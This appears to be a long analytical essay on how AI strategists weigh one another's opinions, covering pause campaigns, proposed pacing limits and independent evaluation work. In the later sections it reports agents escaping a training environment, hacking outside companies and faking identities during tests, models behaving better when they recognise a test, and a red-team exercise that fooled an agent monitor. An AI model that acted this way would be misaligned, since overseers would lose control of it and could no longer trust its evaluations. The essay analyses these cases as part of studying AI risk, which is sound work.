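If the facts fit both accounts, it is tempting to count heads. Averaging many people's estimates usually gives a better answer than any one person's because their errors partly cancel out, but less cancels if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* people are equally accurate, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate is

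*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 20 people and a correlation of 0.4, this is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.4) = 20/8.6, or about 2.3.

| Average correlation | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | at most 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | at most 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | at most 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | at most 1.25 |

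At a correlation of 0.4, asking another 80 people adds almost nothing. This makes a large difference to the Condorcet calculation. Suppose that 15 of 20 strategists say a lab helps, and that each is right 60% of the time. If they judged independently, someone who began at even odds should now be 98% sure that it helps. If the 20 are worth only 2.3 people, the margin of ten votes shrinks to about 1.2, and she should be only about 62% sure. (The formula is for averages of numerical estimates, so this is a rough guide for votes.)

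Agreement alone does not show that the correlation is high. Twenty people who each add up a bill correctly will agree without having copied one another. The formula uses the correlation between people's errors, which nobody can calculate for AI strategists without already knowing the right answers. The 0.4 is only an illustration, so the best anyone can do is look at how the strategists formed their opinions.

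Shared sources are the easiest cause to see. Within five days of METR's announcement, AP (2026), Lorica, Bot Mutiny, Cotra, Brinsa and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, all published pieces about it. All six were reporting one estimate, which METR had made largely from Anthropic's own data, so any error in it would appear in all of them. A reader who came across all six might wrongly feel that the evidence for a doubling was overwhelming. Their opinions about what the doubling means are more independent. Lorica thought the finding significant despite its limits, while Mowshowitz thought that "we are running out of time".

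Opinions can also rest on a shared premise. People who think rivals would race regardless will tend to favour Anthropic, while those who think advanced AI is impossible to control will tend to oppose it. If a thousand people took one of these beliefs from the same few writers, their opinions of the company mostly reflect that one belief.

On the equal weight view, a lasting split is evidence that everyone's judgement is poor, but this evidence is weaker when the split is between two camps than when it is among people who thought separately. A strategist who began 90% confident that ten independent judges were each right 90% of the time, rather than 55%, was only about 5% confident after seeing them split 5 to 5. Now suppose the ten form two groups of five, and everyone in a group follows the same leader. The two leaders will disagree on 18% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, and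 on about half if each is right 55% of the time. After seeing the split, she should therefore still be about 77% confident that her colleagues are good judges. But she can't keep her 80% estimate of the lab, because the other camp's leader is as reliable as hers.

### Who takes the job

Opinions inside a lab would be lopsided even if working there changed nobody's mind. Suppose 1,000 informed people are evenly divided over whether a lab helps. Of the 500 who think it helps, 20% take a job there. Of the 500 who think it hurts, only 2% do, perhaps hoping to improve it from inside. The lab then has 110 informed employees, and 100 of them, or 91%, think it helps. Among the 890 people outside, 45% think so.

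The lab's hiring has already sorted people by the answer they would give, so it is a mistake to treat the 91% as a finding about the question. Someone who met only the employees would think the question nearly settled, even though nobody in the example has changed their mind, been dishonest or been swayed by money. Each employee's opinion could be as well founded as anyone else's.

Departures also skew opinion within a lab, because employees who come to think it does harm are more likely to leave, and the remaining staff are then more likely to approve of it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a dispute, so a survey of OpenAI's staff in 2022 would have missed some of the people best placed to criticise it. Researchers who wanted to learn whether working at a lab changes people's minds would need to survey them before they joined and again some years later, including those who had left.

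Critics sort themselves in the same way. Someone who thinks safety-focused labs are harmful is more likely to join a pause campaign, and will then spend much of the week with people who agree. Unanimity among campaigners is therefore as uninformative as it is among lab staff.

### Money, careers and friends

Jobs can also change opinions, and Karnofsky's case is the clearest. 80,000 Hours told listeners that his wife cofounded Anthropic and is its president, that this gives him a large financial stake in its success, and that nobody could see him as independent wherever he worked. The 2025 critic says that Karnofsky was living with Amodei and Amodei's sister when he recommended the grant to OpenAI, and that he later advised the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic.

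Under the independence principle, these are proper grounds for trusting his opinion less, because a person can cite them without assuming that he is wrong about Anthropic. They also connect several opinions that might look separate. If Karnofsky's advice led Moskovitz to invest, their two judgements in Anthropic's favour are weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

Tallinn says his giving depends partly on his wealth, so some safety groups have an indirect interest in the success of AI companies. He has sought to fund projects including speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. A group that relies on his grants may therefore campaign against the labs while depending on their profits. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

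METR also has ties to AI companies. It took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, but it used free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models). It also needs access that a company could refuse next time. Both are reasons for it to be gentle. Yet in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it said that the August report understated the acceleration. These criticisms are easier to trust than praise would have been, because they could annoy the company.

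For example, suppose an employee has a 95% chance of saying her lab helps if it does, and an 85% chance of saying so if it doesn't. If a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the lab helps, her praise should raise that estimate only to about 53%. But if she says the lab does harm, the estimate should drop to 25%, because she is three times as likely to say this if it is true. If a campaigner has the opposite leanings, his criticism should lower the listener's estimate only to about 47%, while his praise should raise it to 75%.

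By this standard, Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic's departure would slow AI down deserves more weight than his praise of the company, and the critic's compliment to Amodei over the ban on state laws deserves more weight than another complaint would. Anthropic's statement about its threshold is harder to classify. It would be an admission against interest if it frightened investors, but they might be pleased to hear that the company's AI is speeding up its research.

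The critics have careers and loyalties too. Someone who has said for years that Anthropic is making things worse has a reputation to protect, and may have friends who would be disappointed by a change of mind. A campaigner's donors may expect regular alarming news. These interests usually involve less money than shares in a large AI company, but money is only one source of bias. Someone who quit a well-paid lab job on principle has a strong motive to believe that leaving was right.

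A strategist also can't ignore everyone with ties to a lab. The people who know most about Anthropic have worked there, invested in it, competed with it or argued with it for years. If she discards all of them, she is left with people who know little about it. It makes more sense to discount each opinion by how likely the person was to hold it whether or not it was true, and to give more attention to opinions people held at some personal loss.

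### Biased people can be right

A strategist who decides that an opinion is worthless as evidence should go back to what she would have thought without it, not move in the opposite direction. If she starts out 50% confident that Anthropic does good, hears that Karnofsky favours the company, and then discounts his opinion completely because of his marriage, she should return to 50%. Dropping to 40% would treat his stake in the company as evidence that it does harm, even though he would have the same stake if it did good.

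Karnofsky's arguments can also be judged separately from his opinion, because whether rivals would speed up or slow down if Anthropic closed does not depend on who raises the question. Somebody with no shares in any AI company could study how those rivals responded to earlier events, and might find that he is correct. Similarly, Hao's account of Google's delay would still support the claim that OpenAI brought the race forward, even if a critic repeated that claim for the wrong reasons.

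Bias makes an argument less safe to rely on as presented, because people choose what to include. The 2025 critic left out most of the good things Anthropic's staff had done, while saying that it felt unfair to do so. A company's risk report can also be accurate in every sentence and still omit the figure that would worry its readers, such as a speed-up of 1.97 that the public knew only as less than 2. When someone with a stake in the outcome makes a good argument, it helps to hear next from someone with opposite interests who knows the same facts.

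## Pause campaigns, and whether people disagree about the same question

Counting opinions is also misleading when people have answered different questions. A strategist who says that pausing AI would be a mistake may mean that a pause would do harm, that no government could enforce one, or that asking for one would backfire. In 2023 Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hosted a debate on the EA Forum about whether to pause. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would help.

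### What the debaters wanted to pause

They roughly agreed on how a pause would work. Governments that joined would ban training models above some size, such as those that used more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. These governments would track high-performance chips to catch violators at home, and would refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. Smaller models would remain legal, perhaps regulated by an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration.

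Timing and length were another matter. Thousands of people, including many of the debaters, had signed an open letter earlier that year asking for a six-month pause, but nobody in the debate would defend it. Most thought the companies would need six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. The signatories had put their names to a compromise between proposals that were quite different:

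- In a *surgical pause*, the leading labs wait until dangerous AI is close and then spend their lead over rivals on safety work. A lab two years ahead could stop for almost two years.
- A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have a regulator able to test advanced models.
- A *total stop* has no planned end. It appeals to people who think a dangerous AI could fool any regulator or escape during the tests.

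Supporters mainly wanted time for safety research and for governments to prepare. Opponents replied that researchers learn more from advanced models, so a year spent with weaker ones is worth less. They also worried about *compute overhang*. Chips would keep improving during a pause, and companies could stockpile them. When the pause ended, companies might jump straight to a much more powerful system instead of getting there in steps that people could learn from.

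Nora Belrose, whose post drew most of the argument, expected the least cautious researchers to join labs in countries that had not paused. She also expected legal labs to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and the debate over when to resume to become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett worried that a temporary ban might never end, as happened with the ban on above-ground nuclear testing.

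These objections apply to different kinds of pause. Careless developers gain ground only if a pause leaves them out. Compute overhang would be a problem even if every country joined, unless the agreement also limited chips. The need for advanced models is a reason to pause later. Barnett's worry counts most against a total stop.

Even when the debaters discussed the same precedent, they judged success by different standards. One commenter thought the spread of nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible. David Manheim replied that treaties had kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would otherwise have been, and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had worked. Both can be right about nuclear weapons, because a treaty that most countries obey succeeds if each extra arsenal adds a little danger, but fails if one is enough to cause disaster. Barnett thought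 a ban on AI had to be nearly perfect, because stopping work in the United States achieves little if someone can train the same system in Switzerland.

Afterwards, one supporter of a pause wrote that the biggest surprise had been how misleading the terms were, since many opponents had been attacking something that supporters weren't proposing. (It can't have helped that most participants posted one long essay and never answered anybody else's.)

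### Three claims about a pause

Someone who "supports a pause" may believe any of these:

- An enforced worldwide pause would be good.
- A partial pause, which some countries or companies ignore, would be good.
- Campaigning for a worldwide or a partial pause is good.

Suppose two strategists agree that a worldwide pause is worth +50 and a partial one −20, because a partial pause hands the lead to less careful developers. If governments do pause, she thinks there is a 40% chance that they will enforce it worldwide, and he thinks there is a 20% chance. Their expected values are

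0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 20 = +8

0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20 = −6.

She supports a pause and he opposes it, although they agree about how good each kind of pause would be. If *q* is the chance of worldwide enforcement, the expected value of a pause changes sign when 50*q* = 20(1 − *q*), so *q* = 2/7, or about 29%. If they treat each other as peers and both move to 30%, they both get an expected value of +1 and can only argue about whether that is worth the trouble.

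The example assumes that governments take whatever pause they can get. One writer who followed the debate pointed out that they could instead negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough other countries did. A failed negotiation then does no harm, and his 20% chance of success gives an expected value of 0.2 × 50 = +10. The danger is that talks create so much political momentum that governments sign a bad deal anyway. If that happens in a fraction *m* of the failures, the expected value is 10 − 16*m*, which is positive as long as *m* is below 62.5%. So believing that China would never agree is not, by itself, a reason to oppose negotiating.

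Campaigns need a separate calculation because most of them fail. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of bringing about the original, unconditional pause and a 90% chance of failing. Her +8 for the pause becomes +0.8. If she expects a failed campaign to do 1 unit of harm by making the cause look extreme, her total is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. His −6 becomes −0.6, but if he expects a failed campaign to leave 1 unit of good behind, such as better tracking of chips, his total is −0.6 + 0.9 = +0.3. She therefore opposes the campaign even though she favours the pause, while he supports the campaign despite opposing the pause.

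In the 2023 debate, Holly Elmore, who was already leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, argued for taking the case to the public, since people in most Western countries dislike AI and can vote. Whether protests work is a political question, and knowing a great deal about neural networks doesn't make someone a peer in disagreements about it. Politicians may not notice which kind of pause a campaigner wants. In 2026 one guide to writing to Congress told readers not to worry about whether to request a halt now or the means to halt later, because a staffer would probably just add a tally mark for AI regulation. Campaigners' disagreement over which pause to request may therefore matter little until someone has to draft a bill.

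A partial pause could also help bring about a worldwide one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. For anyone who finds this plausible, a flat −20 is the wrong score for a short partial pause, because part of its value lies in raising the chance of a worldwide agreement.

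### When people want different things

The two strategists agreed on the payoffs, but real strategists may not, and some of their differences may be about values. For example, they may disagree about the value of faster progress to people now alive, which Bostrom put first in his paper on timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

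Suppose a five-year pause would cut the risk of human extinction by 2 percentage points but delay cures that could have saved 200 million people. Among the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the lower risk would save 160 million lives on average, so someone who counts only those people would oppose the pause. Someone who accepts the same forecasts but also counts just 10 billion people who might live later would get 360 million and support it.

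People also disagree about who might take over. In the 2023 debate, Quintin Pope thought the biggest threat from AI was that it would centralise power in dictators or corporations, and he opposed rules that favoured a few big, supposedly safer companies. His view combines a forecast of what regulators would do with a judgement about how bad rule by a few humans would be compared with rule by AI. If a pause lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a human one by 4, it looks good to someone who thinks the two equally bad, but not to someone who thinks a permanent human tyranny would be 1.5 times as bad, because 4 × 1.5 is 6, which is more than 5.

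People who mainly want to prevent vast future suffering have a further reason to differ. A pause that saves humanity from extinction also preserves its chance to spread suffering across space, along with its chance to prevent it. Such a person might value even a perfectly enforced pause at close to zero. Keeping the partial pause at −20, the value someone puts on a worldwide pause determines how likely enforcement has to be:

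| Value of a worldwide pause | Chance of worldwide enforcement needed |
|---|---|
| +200 | 9% |
| +50 | 29% |
| +20 | 50% |
| +5 | 80% |

A split that comes from values is weak evidence that anybody has misjudged the facts. Ten judges who were each right 90% of the time would seldom split evenly, so an even split suggests they are less reliable than that, but only if they are all trying to answer the same question. Suppose ten strategists know exactly what a pause would do, but only five of them count future generations. In the example of the delayed cures, they would split five to five. It would be a mistake to become less sure of the 2-point reduction in risk because of that split.

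The split could still matter in another way, since thoughtful people who disagree about future generations may have reason to be less sure of their ethics. More research on AI would not remove that doubt about ethics.

Values probably don't explain most of the real dispute. The supporter who complained about misleading terms became convinced that the "vast majority" of the differences were about predictions. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists seemed open to evidence that particular systems were safe. Some disagreements that seem to be about values also come from different forecasts. The writer who suggested a conditional treaty put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of human extinction or severe decline within a century. A reader objected that the evidence for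 this decline was very thin. Anyone who expects such a decline will be less keen on a long pause, whatever they think about future generations.

Strategists could separate the two kinds of dispute by asking what each would support if the other's forecasts were true. Amodei has answered a question of this sort. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and the people who want a pause disagree about at least one matter of fact. "Infeasible" refers to the chance of enforcing a pause, while "undesirable" means that he would not put a worldwide pause at +50 even if he could have one.

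### Whether the companies wish they could slow down

The chance of a worldwide pause depends on why companies are racing. Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, though all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. If they are right, the companies need a way to trust one another, which checks on compliance could provide.

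In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky called this view "really weird". He agrees that when everyone wishes they could stop, as with littering, people should act as they would want others like them to act. But he thinks too many AI developers want to race, some perhaps even at a small risk of destroying the world. He therefore thinks his leaving the race would have very little connection with anyone else's decision to leave.

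If he is right, a voluntary agreement will fail however well it verifies compliance, because some companies don't want what it offers. That objection doesn't apply to an enforced worldwide pause. Karnofsky said in the same interview that the only way to be really safe would be to get out of the race and make everyone follow the same rules, and he scored humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10. He and a pause campaigner could agree that worldwide enforcement would be good and disagree only about how likely it is.

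Since then, several companies have at least talked as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 staff at the leading labs asked for Washington's help with a slowdown plan, writing that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* points out that they wanted the tools to slow down later and did not call for a change of speed now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said development might need pacing after the company's own agents hacked into outside firms.

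In September, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. A leader may favour a slowdown that preserves its lead, and companies trailing it may favour one that stops the leader first, so neither side's approval is strong evidence.

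What companies give up is more informative. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September, when one of its agents broke out of a training environment, and that the pause did real harm to its competitive position. That counts somewhat against Karnofsky's picture, though one company pausing after an accident is very different from all of them agreeing to stop.

### The 2025 statement and Tegmark's two camps

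In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

Tegmark thinks people who worry about AI safety have split into two camps. Camp A says superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that it is better for their own company or country to build it first. Camp B says racing to build it is bad, because superintelligence could be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny or extinction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of every leading American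 AI company, and none signed.

That shows a real disagreement, which the 2023 wording had hidden. But a person can accept both camps' slogans, as Karnofsky more or less does, because "inevitable" is a forecast about enforcement and "bad" is a judgment of the outcome. The statement also doesn't show why someone refused to sign it. They might think a ban would be harmful or impossible to enforce, or they might have been worried about their job. Tegmark heard the last reason from someone at a leading company who would otherwise have signed.

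A small poll of EA Forum users suggests that many people fit neither camp. Of 39 voters, 13% wanted artificial general intelligence never to be built, 26% wanted a pause now, and 21% wanted one if a particular event or threshold arrived. Another 31% preferred some other regulation, and only 5% wanted to speed up development in a safe American lab. The poll was prompted by a complaint that the movement's money and influence supported racing, but it can't show whether that is true because nobody from the big funders voted.

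### Limits with no number in them

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

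Their suggested measure is *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him accepting that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

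Four days after the proposal, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) is eager to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining results. But o3 scored 149 for capability against 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models as equals. It would also encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

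OpenAI and Anthropic do agree on some substantive points. Both want shared limits that depend on safeguards, both have published figures that help their rivals, and their argument about perplexity is mostly about how to measure progress. But Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit can be proposed before its number is set, but until somebody sets it, no company has agreed to give anything up.

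In a second essay on November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the company was also delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

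Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. He optimistically supposes that self-improving AI will need six more generations of Claude to become powerful enough to be decisive. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Lifland's group thinks many years are necessary.

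Amodei's reason for slowing down is close to the case for a surgical pause. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, whereas today's models are a "gold mine". Someone could therefore have opposed the 2023 letter and supported slowing down in 2026 without changing their general view of pauses. But Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, which is what pause campaigners want. The campaigners and the labs now use much of the same vocabulary and believe that AI is moving too fast, but they still disagree about how long to wait and whether to stop.

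OpenAI's principle could cover either position. Taken literally, it would halt any lab that reached a limit without adequate safeguards. If the first limit were at the level of today's best models, the principle could amount to the pause Lifland's group wants. If it were far above that level, nothing would change for years. A better test of agreement would be to ask everyone who supports limits whether Anthropic should start training its next model in January.

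## Evaluation work, and whether evidence could settle the dispute

The limits OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind would require someone to measure what a model can do and judge whether its safeguards are adequate, which evaluators already do. Informed strategists still disagree about whether this work makes catastrophe less likely, even though it ought to be the easiest of the three efforts to judge, since much of its output is published measurements.

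### From a test to a safer decision

A test lowers risk only if somebody acts differently because of it. Evaluators give a model tasks that resemble a danger, such as helping to make a biological weapon or doing an AI researcher's job. The company or a government has already set a threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger precautions. If the model reaches it, the company delays the release or adds safeguards, or a government makes the company do so. In its progress report for November 2025, METR described its work as contributing to companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk.

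In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, so it released the model with classifiers to block answers that might provide it.

For testing to prevent harm, a test must find the dangerous ability, the finding must cross the threshold, the company must act, and its action must work. If each step succeeds 70% of the time once the previous one has, testing prevents the harm in 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of cases. That would be well worth having if the other 76% turned out no worse than they would have without a test, but critics of evaluation work think some of them do turn out worse.

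### Where the steps break

In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not find the limit. METR still judged, partly from a little extra information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When METR assessed the next version in September, it ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests had also become too easy. As fewer tests remain hard enough to be useful, outside assessments depend more on information from the company.

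A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

A weak test can be worse than none. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability, and it adds safeguards whenever the chance is above 10%. With no test, it adds them. Now it runs a test that it believes catches the ability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. The model passes, and the company's estimate falls to

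(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%,

so it leaves the safeguards out. But if the model can hide the ability, and the test really catches it only 30% of the time, the true figure is 0.14/0.86, or about 16%, and the company should have kept them.

The same bad test would do some good at a company that adds safeguards only when a model fails a test, because catching 30% of dangerous models is better than catching none. So whether a weak test helps or hurts depends on how careful the company would have been without it. I suspect many arguments about false reassurance are really about this.

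Thresholds have their own weaknesses. Anthropic writes its own, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. Outsiders therefore have to follow the wording as well as the results, though the update doesn't show that Anthropic made the threshold easier to stay under. Some results also fall almost exactly at the threshold, as Anthropic's research acceleration did in August. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In Anthropic's defence, it thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers of the public report still couldn't have told how close the company was to the threshold.

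Then somebody has to carry out the action. The classifiers from May 2025 were off for one group of users until April 2026, as the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* records. Here the test had done its job and the company had chosen a sensible safeguard, and for eleven months nobody there noticed the gap. (Contractors are probably a less likely source of a biological attack than the general public, which may be the best that anyone can say for it.)

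### When testing does harm of its own

Companies can use evaluations as publicity. METR's summary of its September assessment appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary first, and although METR approved the final text, readers see an independent organisation's name on words the company helped to choose. Frightening results can also serve as advertising, because a model that needs special precautions sounds worth paying for.

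This objection is weaker when a company publishes things that make it look bad. Mowshowitz (2026) admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, since Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it "did not have to disclose". His favourable verdict assumes that the company did not leave out the worst facts without saying so.

Evaluators can also help developers build stronger models. METR said it would need more hard, realistic tasks to find the limits of Mythos 5. Developers want such tasks too, because reinforcement learning works best on problems with answers that a computer can check. Detailed findings about how one company speeds up its research could also help its rivals do the same. Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting METR's evidence. Withholding such findings may avoid speeding up the race, but it requires readers to trust the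 evaluator.

Evaluations sometimes cause harm themselves. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident, in which agents created fake human identities to manipulate people during security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. A critic can say that these people would have been left alone without the tests. A supporter can reply that the models would have done such things eventually, and that it was better to find out while someone was watching.

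In August, METR said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But attackers had targeted METR itself. They stole one of its access keys in March and ran up a large bill, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds the secrets of several AI companies is one more place those secrets could be stolen from.

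### What each side can take from the events of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. The terms differed a good deal between METR's three most recent pieces of work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the narrowest access, for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

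| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, and the model itself for ten business days | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Veto it or redact any part |
| November, research acceleration | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so |

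Anthropic redacted nothing in October. After the heavy redactions in November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Supporters of evaluation work can point out that the November assessment surprised people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In the week it came out, Anthropic still wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Within days the company said it had met the threshold, and at the end of the month it postponed training its next model.

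The timing of Anthropic's new statement suggests to me that METR may have influenced it, because companies seldom revise a statement to investors within days for no reason. But lawyers preparing a share sale might have insisted on the change with or without METR, and a critic will answer that none of this shows METR changing a decision. Anthropic attributed the statement to what it expected from future models, and Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, before METR had finished. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the right one.

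The dispute at OpenAI is harder to interpret. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He had been METR's technical contact while it investigated the July break-in, and he said that talking to METR was his job.

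In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that OpenAI was still working out its policies during that investigation, and that remaining staff now had to guess what was allowed. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to give evaluators less access, although Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees.

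People who doubt evaluation work may conclude that it depends on employees the company can fire, while people who believe in it may conclude that OpenAI would hardly police conversations with an evaluator who had no influence. Both inferences are weak while the public doesn't know what the three shared, because a company enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule would look much the same from outside. OpenAI's next steps will be better evidence, since the researchers' worst fear was mistaken if METR gets the promised access and correct if OpenAI quietly drops the promise.

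### Hidden failure

*Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a forum post that Luc Brinkman cowrote, gives a name to the underlying difficulty. A *hidden failure* is a project that has no good effect, or a bad one, without the people running it realising. They may have picked a problem that matters little, or a solution that doesn't solve it, or they may have carried out a good plan badly. The post separates *adoption*, which is whether anyone uses the work, from *effectiveness*, which is whether using it makes the world safer, and treats impact as the product of the two:

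impact = adoption × effectiveness.

Adoption is fairly easy to see, but a project can make things worse even if it has users, citations and funding, and its founders' friends all think it is a success.

In the equation, adoption can't be negative, so it affects only the size of the impact, and effectiveness alone determines whether the impact is good or bad. If evaluations do more to reassure companies than to warn them, each new company that adopts them adds to the harm. The growth of evaluation work over the past few years is therefore not evidence that it helps.

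Much of the evidence evaluators can offer for the value of their work is that AI companies use it. In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and in May METR expected the company to update the published version of another report that METR had criticised. Better reports are welcome, but they did not reduce the danger if Anthropic would have run the same models with the same safeguards anyway.

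One finding from the first half of 2026 comes closer to showing whether the work is effective. A researcher from METR spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find this very hard to do. The result gives the company specific weaknesses to fix, and others can later check whether it fixed them. It still doesn't show that a catastrophe has become less likely, since the dangerous behaviour might take a form that nobody thought to act out.

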